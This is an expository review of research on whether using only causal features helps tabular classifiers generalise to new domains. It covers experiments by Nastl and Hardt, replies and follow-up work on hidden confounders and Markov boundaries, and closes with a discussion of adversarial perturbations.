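Nastl and Hardt tested the advice to use only causes on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural domains such as different groups of people. They sorted the features for every task by consulting research and official sources, and in some cases a doctor. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included features that plausibly affected the outcome and features where the influence might run both ways.

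In the diabetes task, the domains were groups defined by race. Four of the 25 features were causal, including education and past smoking. The arguably causal set had 17 features. It included those four and others such as obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

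Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, with methods ranging from decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every available feature were the most accurate in the training domain and in the new one, within statistical uncertainty. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the strictly causal features came last.

The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for models using causal features either, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger than for models using all features. It was clearly smaller only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model with causal features gave everyone the more common answer. Models with causal features essentially gave everyone the more common answer in seven of the 16 tasks.

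Features that are effects of the outcome were unexpectedly useful in the five tasks that included them. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

IRM and four related methods could run on eight of the tasks, where they never beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. When one did produce a list of causes of unemployment, the list included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

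The causal models did worse partly because they had less information. For two tasks based on intensive-care records, the causal set had only five of the 7,491 features. The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison because it keeps far more of the data. In that comparison, the drops in accuracy were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks, so causal status made little difference to stability in these tables.

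Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few wrongly sorted features could explain the result. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, which is about as clear a cause of the outcome as any feature in the study.

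Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory itself. Predictors that use all features may do well because the domains differ mainly in how common each combination of features is. The best prediction for a given combination would then be the same in every domain, so it would make sense to approximate it as closely as possible using all the data. Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

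### Causal features that shifted

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the experiment did not meet the conditions of the theory it tested. They looked at the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, where models using only causal features had fallen furthest behind models using all features. Several features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation had hardly changed, and under those conditions a model that uses all features should perform better.

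They argue that a true mechanism would not have changed, so either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders were at work. But a feature's relation to the outcome can also change while the mechanism stays the same. Suppose an outcome occurs only when two causes are both present. If the second cause becomes rarer, the first predicts the outcome less well. A change in the relation between one feature and the outcome therefore does not prove that the feature was mislabelled.

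The reply defends the theory better than it defends the advice to use only causes as predictors. An analyst who follows that advice must choose the causes before seeing the new domain, and experts who consulted the research literature still chose features whose relation to the outcome changed. Machlanski and colleagues accept that causal insight into new domains cannot be reduced to a rule for selecting features.

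### Hidden confounders that shift

In *When Shift Happens* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame unrecorded confounders whose distribution differs between domains. In data on food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives help.

A small example shows how this can favour non-causal features. Let U be a hidden confounder with variance 1, and let

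X ← U + A  
Y ← X + U  
R ← U + B

where A and B are independent noise with variance 1. X is a cause of Y, while R merely reflects U. In the training domain U averages 0, and the best prediction from X alone is 1.5X, with an error of 0.5. In a new domain where U averages 3, the error rises to 2.75. The best training prediction from X and R together has an error of 0.33, which rises only to 1.33. Adding the non-causal feature improves accuracy in both domains and also makes the loss smaller, as Nastl and Hardt found.

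The causal feature fails here because its learned weight includes an extra 0.5 from the confounder, on top of X's true effect of 1 on Y. Reddy and colleagues recommend that models learn relations specific to each domain instead of a single invariant one. In the example, a model trained on many domains could receive the average of X in each domain as an extra input. The model could infer the average of U from it, and so keep its error at 0.5 without any labels from the new domain.

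The figures are average percentages correct in the new domain across eight of the tabular tasks, for several training methods. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and Group DRO trains for the group on which the model does worst.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
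| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |

With these methods, models scored 3 to 7 points higher using all features than using only the strictly causal ones. For XGBoost, the drop from the training domain was also smaller with all features, at 8.2 points compared with 11.3 for the strictly causal ones. But the neural network and Group DRO did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, so the advantage of all features over this broader causal set is small and depends on the method. IRM's low scores are less informative because each is an average over five randomly chosen training settings.

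The evidence that hidden confounders caused these results is weaker than the theory. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known, and took the large values as a sign of hidden confounding. This quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for an outcome with two possible values, but seven of their eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so the estimation method must be unreliable here. Even a correct large value could have other explanations, such as eligibility rules that differ between states.

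### Evidence in favour of causal structure

Causal knowledge has worked better as a loose guide than as a strict rule for selecting features. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features for tabular models. When the researchers shifted the features but kept the mechanism fixed, the system's performance dropped roughly a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-guided methods. The invariance argument predicts an advantage under this kind of shift.

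The researchers also tested natural changes in American census data: from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. The system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. One of the correlation-based methods performed worse than a model using the raw features in two of the three tests, so constructing features from correlations can hurt performance. But the system did not use only causes of the outcome, so its success does not contradict the results of Nastl and Hardt.

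*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains why a strict rule discards too many predictors. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two symptoms, and the new population has a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in that population, but the other may not, in which case the model should keep it. When there are no hidden confounders, the largest safe set of predictors leaves out only the effects of Y whose own mechanisms have changed, along with everything those effects influence.

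Usually nobody knows which effects have changed, but a few labelled cases from the new domain can help. Kostin and colleagues studied how to use such cases to choose among linear models trained on plentiful old data, each with a different set of features. If the best model's error is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, their procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ new cases to find it. Picking the model with the lowest error on the new cases may require on the order of 1/Δ². For a margin of 0.01, that means hundreds of cases rather than tens of thousands, depending on constants.

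They also proved that no method can reliably do better than 1/Δ. Causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ greatly, because large changes in the mechanisms create large margins. When the domains are similar, the candidates have similar errors, so choosing between them gains little.

Causal structure might also help a model relearn quickly after a change. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, tested a conjecture that the model whose arrows point from cause to effect always adapts fastest. If a cause and its effect can each take 20 values and the distribution of the cause changes, this correct model has to update 20 parameters, and a model with the arrow reversed has to update 420. The correct model was faster in this case, but the reversed model was sometimes faster after an intervention on the effect, which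 refutes the conjecture.

### Knowing the right features and finding them

Identifying the relevant features is also a practical problem. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of features that contains all the information in the table about the outcome. Unlike the set in the invariance argument, it includes effects.

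Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, built 3,450 artificial prediction tasks from known causal models, with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples each. They compared predictors trained on all features with predictors trained on only the true Markov boundary. Training on the boundary alone reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and by 24% for a neural network. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores many irrelevant features.

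The benefit comes from having fewer weights to estimate. In ordinary linear regression with p features, n samples and noise variance σ², estimating the weights adds an error of

σ²p/(n − p − 1).

With 1,000 samples, this is 0.25σ² for 200 features and 0.02σ² for the 20 that matter. Leaving out a feature in the boundary adds an error that more data cannot remove.

Algorithms that find the boundary from data provided little of this benefit. The true boundary helped most in larger tables, but one algorithm finished no tasks with 100 features, and none ran on more than 200. With 200 features, the most reliable algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but improved TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, in only 37.4%. The algorithms often missed boundary features, which harms prediction more than including unnecessary ones.

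Training and test data came from the same distribution in every task, so the benchmark did not test changes of domain. A feature caused by the outcome that improves predictions in these tasks could make them worse if the mechanism producing that feature changed. Still, the results make the failures on real tables less surprising. Algorithms that struggle to find the relevant features in artificial data that meet the standard assumptions will probably also struggle with hospital or census records, which may not meet them.

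### From new domains to small perturbations

All these studies concern changes in the world that produces the data. An adversarial perturbation alters only the recorded input, so the prediction can change while the outcome stays the same.

The protection that causes give against new domains therefore does not extend to attacks. In the example of X₁ → Y → X₂, if an attacker can alter each recorded value by at most ε, the prediction X₁ moves by at most ε. The prediction 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ also moves by at most 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε. Only the first predictor withstands any change in the noise of X₂, but an attacker can shift both by the same amount. In the example with y = x + s r + noise, dropping r halves the attacker's influence from 2ε to ε, but so would dropping the causal feature x instead.

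Images are also difficult because they have no columns to select. In causal graphs where the label causes the image, the pixels contain only effects of the label, so a network restricted to causes would have no input. A designer could still look for features whose relation to the label is stable, but a small perturbation may be able to reverse such a feature, as in the earlier example of adversarial training.

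Tests in new domains also measure average rather than worst-case accuracy. Nastl and Hardt suggest that standard methods often come close to the best possible predictor on tables with few features, which would leave causal methods little room to do better. That explanation cannot apply to an ordinary image classifier under attack. Its accuracy falls to zero on images that people still recognise easily, so a much better predictor must exist.
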